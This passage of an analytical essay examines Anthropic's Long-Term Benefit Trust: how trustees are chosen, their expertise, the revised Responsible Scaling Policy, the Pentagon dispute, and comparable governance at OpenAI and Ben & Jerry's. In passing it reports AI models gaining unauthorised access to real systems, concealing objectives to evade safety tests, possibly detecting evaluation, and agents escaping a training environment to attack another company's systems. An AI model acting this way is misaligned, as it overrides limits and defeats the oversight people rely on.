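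Matheny seems to have applied a stricter standard to himself than Fontaine did. He resigned to prevent conflicts that might arise from RAND's policy work, whereas Fontaine joined while running a think tank that also works on policy. The two cases may differ in ways that neither the Trust nor Anthropic has explained.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after what the company described as a year-long search and interview process. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves. Morley and colleagues compare this arrangement to the board of a nonprofit hospital.

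Shah is the only current trustee whom Anthropic's board picked directly. He has chaired the Trust from the start and was in office for all four later appointments, so he has probably had more influence over its membership than anyone else. His long service partly addresses the concern that trustees on one-year terms will never come to think like owners, but it also means that a body designed for frequent review has had the same chair for over three years.

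The company still takes part, because the trustees must consult its leaders about each appointment but don't need their agreement. Fontaine's statement on joining, quoted by Anthropic, gives some idea of what this involves. He said that his conversations "with Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT [Trust] team" had convinced him that Anthropic took the challenges of AI seriously, so he had talked with two of its founders before his appointment was announced.

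It is reasonable for candidates to meet the founders they would oversee. But if the founders meet every serious candidate, the trustees will know which ones the founders dislike, and may prefer to avoid an argument over a colleague who hasn't started yet. A right to be consulted can then have much the same effect as a veto. The best evidence against this would be the appointment of someone the founders had openly opposed, and there is no known example.

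The Trust is fairly independent of investors, who have no known role in choosing trustees. It is less independent of Anthropic's founders, who are the people the trustees would most likely have to confront.

### From AI safety to economics and physics

When Christiano left in April 2024, the Trust lost its only member who had made a career of technical AI safety research. None of the four people appointed since has that background.

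- **Fontaine** worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.
- **Cuéllar** served three presidential administrations and helped lead California's working group on the most advanced AI models.
- **Bernanke** led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for his research on banks and financial crises.
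- **Stubbs** helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government.

When Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic wrote that the Trust's composition reflected AI's "significant implications for global health, international security and society as a whole". Shah said trustees needed to understand geopolitical competition, and Daniela Amodei said Bernanke would make Anthropic better at anticipating how AI affects workers.

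There is a good case for some of this, because the trustees mainly choose directors, and a former central banker like Bernanke probably knows more than most AI researchers about what makes a board work under pressure. He has also dealt with institutions whose failure could harm everyone, a danger similar to the one that led Anthropic to create the Trust.

Critics think the new trustees' expertise does not cover the most important risk. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston wrote that foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented on the Trust, but that it had much less expertise in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and in preventing humans from losing control of AI. Mowshowitz doubts the Trust for much the same reason.

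Kingston qualifies this by noting that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, later signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Bernanke evidently takes the danger seriously, perhaps more so than many people in the industry. But believing that AI could be catastrophic doesn't equip someone to judge whether a particular model's safety tests were any good.

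Stubbs may be better placed to do that. According to Kahn, Stubbs has written about whether AI-assisted research can be reproduced when a model gives different answers to the same question. Daniela Amodei praised his record of following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Experimental physicists like him are used to asking how a measurement might mislead, which is a large part of judging safety tests, though he would still have to learn the field.

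On the cover of its October 2026 draft prospectus, Anthropic listed the trustees' intended areas of expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, the same four it gave in 2023. The last three fit the current trustees well, but AI safety no longer does unless the company means the term very broadly. The trustees could fix this by giving the empty fifth seat to an AI safety specialist.

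### What the trustees can find out

According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement that gives the trustees a right to information also lets them request resources from the company. These resources could presumably include money for outside experts, which would partly make up for the lack of a safety researcher among the trustees.

Under Anthropic's safety policy in 2025, the trustees also received reports on a new model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them before the company released it. The company had to consult the trustees before changing the policy. These arrangements give the trustees regular information about the most important decisions, so they don't have to guess what to ask for.

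Anthropic's staff write the reports that the trustees receive, which is a weakness. If a report concluded that a model was safe because it had behaved well in tests, the trustees would need to know whether the model could tell that it was being tested. Christiano would have thought of that at once, but other trustees might not unless somebody independent of the managers had briefed them.

Outside evaluators could brief the trustees. In 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and said it planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on an independent review. Trustees who spoke to METR directly would get a second account of what happened.

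The Trust seems to have few staff of its own. The "LTBT team" that Fontaine mentioned could mean employees or just the other trustees. Five people with demanding careers elsewhere can't study a company of Anthropic's size by themselves, and any staff borrowed from Anthropic would depend on its managers for promotion.

Anthropic said Bernanke would contribute to its economic research as well as serve as a trustee. He will probably learn a good deal from that work, but he may find it harder to judge Anthropic's response to job losses if he has helped to shape the research behind it.

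### The directors they chose

The Trust's directors have much better access to information than the trustees because they see the board's papers and can question managers in person. Narasimhan and Liddell, who sit on the safety and risk committee, should hear about a dangerous model early.

The directors whom the trustees elect are probably less independent when it comes to money. Anthropic's promise that trustees hold no equity does not cover these directors, and companies commonly pay directors in stock. A director with $5 million of Anthropic shares would lose $1 million if delaying a model cut the share price by a fifth. The threat of removal gives such a director a reason to be careful, but owning shares gives them a reason to oppose the delay.

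Narasimhan perhaps has the most relevant experience of the four. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Drug companies have to prove to regulators that a product is safe before selling it, so he must be used to seeing valuable products delayed or abandoned because of test results. Anthropic also wrote that he shares its conviction about AI's potential in medicine, which might make him more eager than most to see new models released.

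The Trust may not have chosen all four directors, since loops only inferred that it had elected Liddell. Kingston, following a suggestion by Stein-Perlman, thought it more likely that Anthropic had counted Daniela Amodei as a Trust appointee when it announced in April that Trust appointees had become a majority of the board. If so, the majority meant to oversee Anthropic's managers included its president. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by saying who elected each director, as it did for Kreps and Hastings.

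### The Public Benefit Report

In 2026 the trustees gained a regular way to address the public. Anthropic assesses its own record in its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, and the assessment ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that the company will publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

Anthropic defines success by five "pillars", which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page sets out as goals for the world:

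1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved, so that people can develop and use powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.
2. AI developers everywhere follow safe practices, backed by law.
3. Democracies keep the lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
4. AI brings economic growth that lets everyone pursue a good life.
5. The benefits reach people everywhere.

Half of the report's twelve pages of assessment cover the two safety pillars. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company trying to avoid discussing safety could easily have filled those pages with descriptions of its good works.

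But goals like these make it hard to hold one company to account. If other AI developers behaved recklessly, the second pillar would suffer even if Anthropic was careful, and if the world economy grew, the fourth might improve without Anthropic's help. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic directly controls only some of the outcomes. The third pillar fits the company's business strategy, because an American company can count building better models faster as helping democracies stay ahead.

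The evidence in the foreword has a similar limitation. Amodei describes how Claude helped the World Health Organization's Africa office produce its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day, and how digital dashboards made from clinic records in Burkina Faso with Claude's help revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. These are real benefits, but they all come from people using Anthropic's product, so they grow with its sales. To show that the mission constrains the company, the report would need to include how often the board delayed a release or turned down revenue for the sake of safety, and how much that cost, or similar measures.

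The Trust's commentary follows the assessment, so the trustees are responding to goals that the company set. It is more like a letter from a supervisory board than an audit, in which an outsider would check the figures against a fixed standard. Still, it partly meets the need for a short annual statement from the trustees. Readers can learn little from praise, because satisfied trustees and merely compliant ones would write much the same thing. They can learn far more from a named failure, especially if the company plays it down in its own assessment and the trustees report the next year whether anyone fixed it.

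### Whether the trustees disagree with management

Most of the trustees' other public statements come from announcements of their arrival or departure. Bahl said the seriousness of Anthropic's leaders had impressed her, Robinson was grateful that the company remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission", and Cuéllar praised the leaders' "genuine commitment" to thinking about the effects of their work. Bernanke praised the governance structure and Stubbs spoke of his hopes for AI, but neither praised the company's leaders in their published statements.

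Nobody would expect criticism in a company's welcome notice, so the compliments are weak evidence that the trustees are too friendly, and equally weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that the Trust has provided "impartial oversight" since early in the company's history. Impartial trustees might well admire the managers, but the public would need to see the trustees disagree with them at least once to know that they are able to.

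No public record appears to show the Trust removing a director, refusing to re-elect one over a safety matter, or opposing a particular decision by management. The decision in February 2026 to drop the commitments to pause was an obvious occasion to oppose management. If Anthropic followed its policy, it consulted the three trustees beforehand, but neither Anthropic nor the Trust appears to have published the trustees' advice.

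A rough calculation shows how little this silence proves. Suppose active trustees would have had three serious disagreements with management since 2023, and each had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders would have heard of none is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

Passive trustees would produce no public disagreements. Someone who started out thinking the two kinds of trustee were equally likely should therefore now put the chance that these trustees are passive at about 58%. That estimate depends mostly on how well Anthropic keeps disagreements private. If each one had a 50% chance of becoming public, the same lack of reports would raise the estimate to 89%.

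The lack of public reports is much better evidence about removals, because outsiders would notice if a director left the board. So the Trust has very probably never used its strongest power to remove a director who wanted to stay. Kreps resigned, and nothing suggests that the trustees forced him out.

Disagreements on the board should be easier to see from now on, because a company listed in the United States must report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must also describe the disagreement. The rule doesn't apply to trustees. If a trustee resigned in protest, the public might learn only that their term had ended, unless they chose to explain.

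## What the company has done when its mission was costly

There is no public record of the trustees opposing Anthropic's managers, so evidence that the mission constrains the company has to come from the company's own decisions. Several of its decisions in 2026 required a choice between safety and revenue, and Anthropic did not always favor the same one. In February it withdrew a promise that might have required it to stop training its best models. At about the same time it refused a demand from the US government, and its executives later said the refusal could cost billions of dollars.

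### The promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. The policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The pause covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

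The old promise applied regardless of what competitors did. If a new model was about to become good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic had not finished the safeguards, the company would have to stop, even if a rival was a month from releasing a similar model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, twelve days after the company announced Series G. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote the stricter set but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

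A promise to delay survives in an appendix, with conditions. It covers "highly capable" models, which for now means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Suppose Anthropic has built one and cannot yet show that it is safe:

- **No rival is close.** Anthropic promises to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
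- **Rivals are close and all of them are careful.** Anthropic promises to match their overall level of safety, and to delay until it can.
- **Rivals are close and one of them is careless.** Neither promise applies.

Keeping the old promise would have been most expensive in the last of these situations, because customers could leave for the careless rival. Delay costs much less when no competitor sells a comparable product.

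Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member who argued against "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

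The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since a pause by one company might well achieve little. But the old promise could do some good even without a pause, because a company that must stop when its safeguards are late has a strong reason to finish them early. Anthropic hopes to get a similar effect from a published "roadmap" of safety goals, though it says these are not hard commitments. GovAI also notes that safety frameworks like this one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so other people had come to rely on the general approach.

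Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. The Center for AI Safety also included the change among its charges against the company in November.

"Withdrawn" is perhaps fairer than "broken", because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and, by its own account, changed the rule before the situation it feared had come about. But that is little comfort to anyone who was counting on the promise, since a company that can withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep was never firmly bound by it.

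The revision cost Anthropic no revenue and removed a risk to future revenue. There is no evidence that investors asked for it. The Series G investors had agreed to invest while the old promise was still in effect, although Anthropic may have told them that a change was coming.

### The Trust's part in the new policy

Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The earlier policy also required Anthropic to consult the trustees. If it followed the same procedure in February, they could object but had no veto.

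The trustees could not count on stopping the change through the board either. The Trust had elected at most three of the six directors, and Dario Amodei could probably have broken a tie. They could have sought a majority by filling their fourth seat, but left it empty until April.

The same revision gave the trustees a new power to approve or reject some of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The company now publishes a report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead, and the board and the Trust hear about it afterwards. But both the board and the Trust must approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies'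 models already pose.

This is the only known case in which the trustees themselves vote on something Anthropic wants to do, instead of acting through directors. It also covers the situation in which the company no longer promises to delay. If a careless rival were close behind, Anthropic would very likely argue that its own model makes little difference, and the trustees would have to accept or reject that argument.

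The new power rests on company policy, though, not on the charter. The board can rewrite the policy after consulting the trustees, even if they disagree. Anthropic issued three further versions between April 2 and May 26, so a clause from February may be gone by the time it is needed.

The trustees also have a smaller power under version 3.0. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the trustees judge that the company has removed so much from the public version that outside researchers could not assess it.

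### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. The two sides later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

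Anthropic would not give way, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, soon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets his department keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts, and the results differ:

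- **San Francisco.** A federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked one of the government's orders on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic in late August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views".
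- **Washington.** On March 9 Anthropic asked the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, to review the other designation, which the department had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. In April the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. On September 25 it upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

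*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late October Anthropic had asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The September ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. After the first rulings in the spring, MeriTalk reported that contractors could still use Claude for other customers and Anthropic could still work with other government agencies.

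The whole Pentagon contract at stake in the refusal was worth about four days of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz's figure for third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion, was 45% above the second quarter's, so second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, which leaves roughly $4.6 billion for the first quarter, or about $51 million a day.

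The label was a much bigger threat than the loss of the contract. Anthropic's executives said it could cost billions of dollars in lost business and reputational harm, CGTN (2026) reported in April. The company was taking in about $18 billion a year at its first-quarter pace, so losing even $2 billion would have hurt. The executives had reason to stress the damage during a lawsuit, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" even as it refused to suspend the label, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

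Revenue then rose two and a half times from the first quarter to the second. Anthropic may still have missed out on customers, and it warned in its October prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" whichever side won. But nobody at the company could have known in February that growth would far exceed the losses. A decision should be judged by the risk people thought they were taking, and by that standard this is the best example of Anthropic putting a principle above money. Amodei also stood by the decision after some investors made clear that they wanted a compromise.

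Fortune attributed the hard line to Amodei. No evidence has emerged that the Trust played a part, though private support from trustees would have left little trace. Amodei could have sought advice from Richard Fontaine, a trustee who had advised the Pentagon, and Chris Liddell, a director who had worked for Trump.

### The model for about forty companies

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that its strongest model was too dangerous for public release and gave only around forty companies access. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, adds that an unauthorised group got into the model on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access to an outside vendor's system.

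The break-in shows that restricting a model protects the public only as well as the least careful company with access guards it. Anthropic therefore gave up sales for less safety than it had intended, but the break-in does not show that it was insincere about the danger.

Nobody outside the company can say how much it gave up. A general release would surely have brought in more customers, but the forty companies presumably paid for their access or will buy more later. News that a model is too powerful to sell can also be good advertising, and Anthropic could use the chips that a general release would have needed to serve customers of its other models. Investors were not put off, judging by the much higher valuation in May.

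Under the February policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for approving releases, and the chief executive shared the final decision on anything that depended on a Risk Report. The managers therefore probably made this choice. The trustees were entitled to receive the Risk Reports and could have objected to a wider release, but it is not known whether they did.

The title of the Tech Trenches post is a fair challenge to the whole record. Anthropic refused the Pentagon when its revenue was growing extremely fast, and it held back a model while its other models sold very well. It withdrew the promise to pause, and keeping that promise could have cost far more than either decision. On this evidence, the company will accept uncertain or moderate losses for its principles but has been careful not to commit in advance to very large ones.

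One weakness of that reading is that a promise to pause and a refusal to build surveillance tools differ in more than what they cost the company. Anthropic can keep Claude and its own staff out of a surveillance programme without anyone else's cooperation, even if the government then buys a different model. A pause is meant to make the world safer, and whether it does depends on what rivals do. Someone who cared only about the mission could therefore keep refusing surveillance work and still think a pause pointless.

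### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

On June 4, three days after Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus, its research institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's own software. They recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

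According to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), they attached the conditions that developers around the world agree and that the agreement be enforceable. The article also mentions an old complaint that Anthropic practises "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

The public version of the prospectus in October took the same position. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will not act alone on "Pacing the Frontier", its plan for slowing the most advanced development. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the rest of the plan has to happen across the industry. Anthropic had already made slowing conditional in February, before either version of the prospectus, so the listing did not cause the change, although the prospect of a listing may have influenced the February policy.

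Anthropic's warning to investors that it might slow or stop development is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, because a company can reserve the right to do something without promising to do it. The warning does give the directors less reason to fear a lawsuit if they choose a pause, because if the share price then collapsed, shareholders would find it hard to claim they hadn't been warned.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, more than four times as many as in Meta's. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research. It also said that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability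 to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result".

A company can pause only for a danger it has noticed. If Anthropic's tests become less reliable while its models do more of the testing, the board could honestly conclude that the safeguards were adequate when they were not. This could happen even if the founders, directors and trustees all wanted to be careful.

It also fits poorly with a business plan that, as Mowshowitz reads it, depends on AI improving AI. A model that could do this is close to what the February policy calls highly capable. Anthropic is thus racing to build the kind of model that it still promises to delay under certain conditions.

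Anthropic also warned that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Much of the cost would then fall on the public, since shareholders can lose at most what their shares are worth.

### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15, eleven days before the public filing, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees have. It compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

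Giving METR access is a real concession, since METR could publish something embarrassing while the company was trying to sell more than $90 billion of stock. The access could also make the stock easier to sell by reassuring buyers who worry about safety. Anthropic gave it voluntarily and could presumably end it, but doing so after a critical report would look bad.

The trustees may have helped to choose METR, if Anthropic treated the October arrangement as part of the review system in its February policy. Under that policy, Anthropic consults the board and the Trust when it selects outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, and the reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company.

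None of the trustees is a safety researcher, so a second account from METR's staff could matter more to them than any formal power in the policy.

### Telling the Trust from the founders

Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted shows that someone at the company put a principle above revenue. Founders who believed in the mission would have refused with or without the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the refusal is not evidence that the trust made a difference.

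| | If the Trust can constrain the company | If it cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Founders who share the mission** | Costly refusals | Costly refusals |
| **Founders who put revenue first** | Refusals that the board or the trustees force on the managers | Few costly refusals |

The record makes the bottom right-hand cell unlikely. It doesn't help us tell the two cells in the top row apart, because we would expect the same behaviour in both. Someone who had no doubts about the founders and thought before February that the Trust had a 30% chance of being effective should still have put that chance at 30% after the Pentagon dispute.

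The Trust may have made it easier for Amodei to ignore investors who disliked his hard line, even without taking any action, because they could not threaten to vote out most of the board. It is hard to know how much difference this made, since investors so scattered and divided would have struggled to organise a revolt within a few weeks anyway. The same protection works just as well when a chief executive is being stubborn rather than principled.

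To see the Trust itself at work, outsiders would need a case in which the founders wanted one thing and the company did another. It might look like this:

- The board delays a model that the founders want to release, with the Trust's directors voting against them.
- The trustees replace a director, and the board then reverses a decision.
- Anthropic becomes noticeably more cautious when directors elected by the Trust gain a majority, and less so when they lose it.
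- The trustees refuse to approve a Risk Report, and Anthropic holds the model back.

No known case fits. The Trust's majority on the board lasted less than seven weeks, from April to May, which is too short a time for comparison. The restricted release also came that spring, but the managers would have had the authority to restrict the model with or without a friendly board. METR's access may have needed the trustees' advice, but there is no sign that the founders opposed it.

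The revision of the safety policy is more informative than the refusals, because Amodei and his colleagues wanted to loosen a constraint. The trustees were entitled to be consulted, but the company still dropped its promise to pause. The trustees may have been persuaded by the argument about careless rivals, which serious people find convincing. They may also have objected and lost, or not wanted a fight two weeks after the company had raised $30 billion. Outsiders cannot tell, because the trustees have not published their advice.

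In the revision, the company gave up its promise to delay when a careless rival is close, and the trustees gained a vote on the argument it would use for going ahead. That vote looks like something the trustees might have bargained for if they could not stop the change, but managers could also have thought of it themselves to make the change seem more responsible.

If the clause is still in force, it could eventually provide better evidence. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, so if one relies heavily on the dangers that rivals already pose, readers will know the trustees must have approved it. A refusal would be harder to see, because the first sign might be only a late report or model.

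## How mission safeguards fared at other companies

Anthropic's trustees and founders have never fought in public, but at other companies the people responsible for protecting the mission have fought managers or owners. At OpenAI they fought a popular chief executive, and at Ben & Jerry's they fought the parent company. At the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, a foundation replaced most of the board in less than a month.

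### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI's business, and its charter put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What We're Watching*. On November 17 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it clearly had the legal power to do. By November 22 Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

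The directors first lost the support of the staff. OpenAI's managers learned of Altman's dismissal from the public announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned that day along with three senior researchers and dozens of others, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Monday more than 500 employees signed a letter that called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", Information Age reported. The signers soon made up more than 90% of the staff and included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.

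Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary but had no vote on the board. Its announcement that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft made the OpenAI staff's threat to follow them credible. Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in, because if the board had held firm, most of the staff might have carried on the same work inside Microsoft, where the charity would have had no say over it.

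Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of their stock, at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. Spread across roughly 770 employees, the full amount would average about $1.3 million each. After the weekend, GZERO Media reported that the sale was in doubt and that Thrive was among the investors who had rallied behind Altman. Once Altman was set to return, the sale was back on, according to a headline by Kate Clark and Maria Heeter on Google News. Nobody knows how many employees signed for the money and how many signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

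The directors also explained themselves badly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes one of their grievances. Altman had told them that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Some employees might have hesitated to sign if they had heard this at the start, rather than hearing about "a breakdown in communication".

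### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI later proposed to end the charity's control of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in charge of a new public benefit corporation. In October 2025 both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company. Microsoft owns 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

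The main conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- **Board seats.** The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It would keep this power even if it sold its 26% stake, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out.
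- **Safety.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- **Resources.** The company must give the foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.
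- **Enforcement.** The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a weakening of its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense and take disputes to a San Francisco court.

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper than Anthropic's Trust in almost every respect. Anthropic's directors have to balance safety against returns, and its trustees have no general power to stop a release. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", but no public official represents the people Anthropic's Trust is meant to benefit.

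These powers are weakened by the overlap between the two boards. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. For the foundation to remove the company's directors by majority vote, at least four of those nine would have to vote against their colleagues. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who joined in September 2026. OpenAI's foundation therefore has the kind of technical safety researcher that Anthropic's Trust has lacked since Christiano left it.

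The foundation could also lose a lot of money by being cautious. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's shares alone at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would have $14 billion less to give away, whereas Anthropic's Trust would lose nothing from a similar fall in Anthropic's value.

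The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. This is slightly unfair to the 2023 board, which tried to do so. Still, no public record appears to show the safety committee halting a release under the new structure.

Outside enforcers have been more active. According to Stan (2026), *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI's record on user safety, data and child protection in June 2026, days after the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing. California is also investigating an incident, made public in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Neither investigation had changed who controls the company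 by the time the critics published their review.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the ice cream maker's social mission to an independent board. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief for the independent directors' side, sets out the terms. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked in writing. According to the brief, Unilever's chief counsel at the time said the company couldn't "run out the clock."

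The arrangement held for about twenty years. According to the brief, the directors prevented a factory closure and resisted cheaper ingredients. Then, in 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank.

- **2022.** Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. The board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, Fortune (2022) reported. A judge refused to block the sale because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to Just Food. The two sides settled in December, and Unilever promised to respect the board's authority.
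- **2024.** The independent directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements on Gaza. They later added criticism of President Trump to the list of things it had suppressed. Unilever denied censorship.
- **March 2025.** Unilever moved to replace Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever. The directors allege that a Unilever executive had told him, "You need to fix your board." Unilever says he resigned voluntarily.
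- **December 2025.** Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's directors and applied it retroactively.
- **January 2026.** Six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported.
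- **July 2026.** The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, had lost its funding and its office. It said it would suspend operations at the end of the year unless a court ruled in its favour, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026).

On August 21, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He acknowledged that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*).

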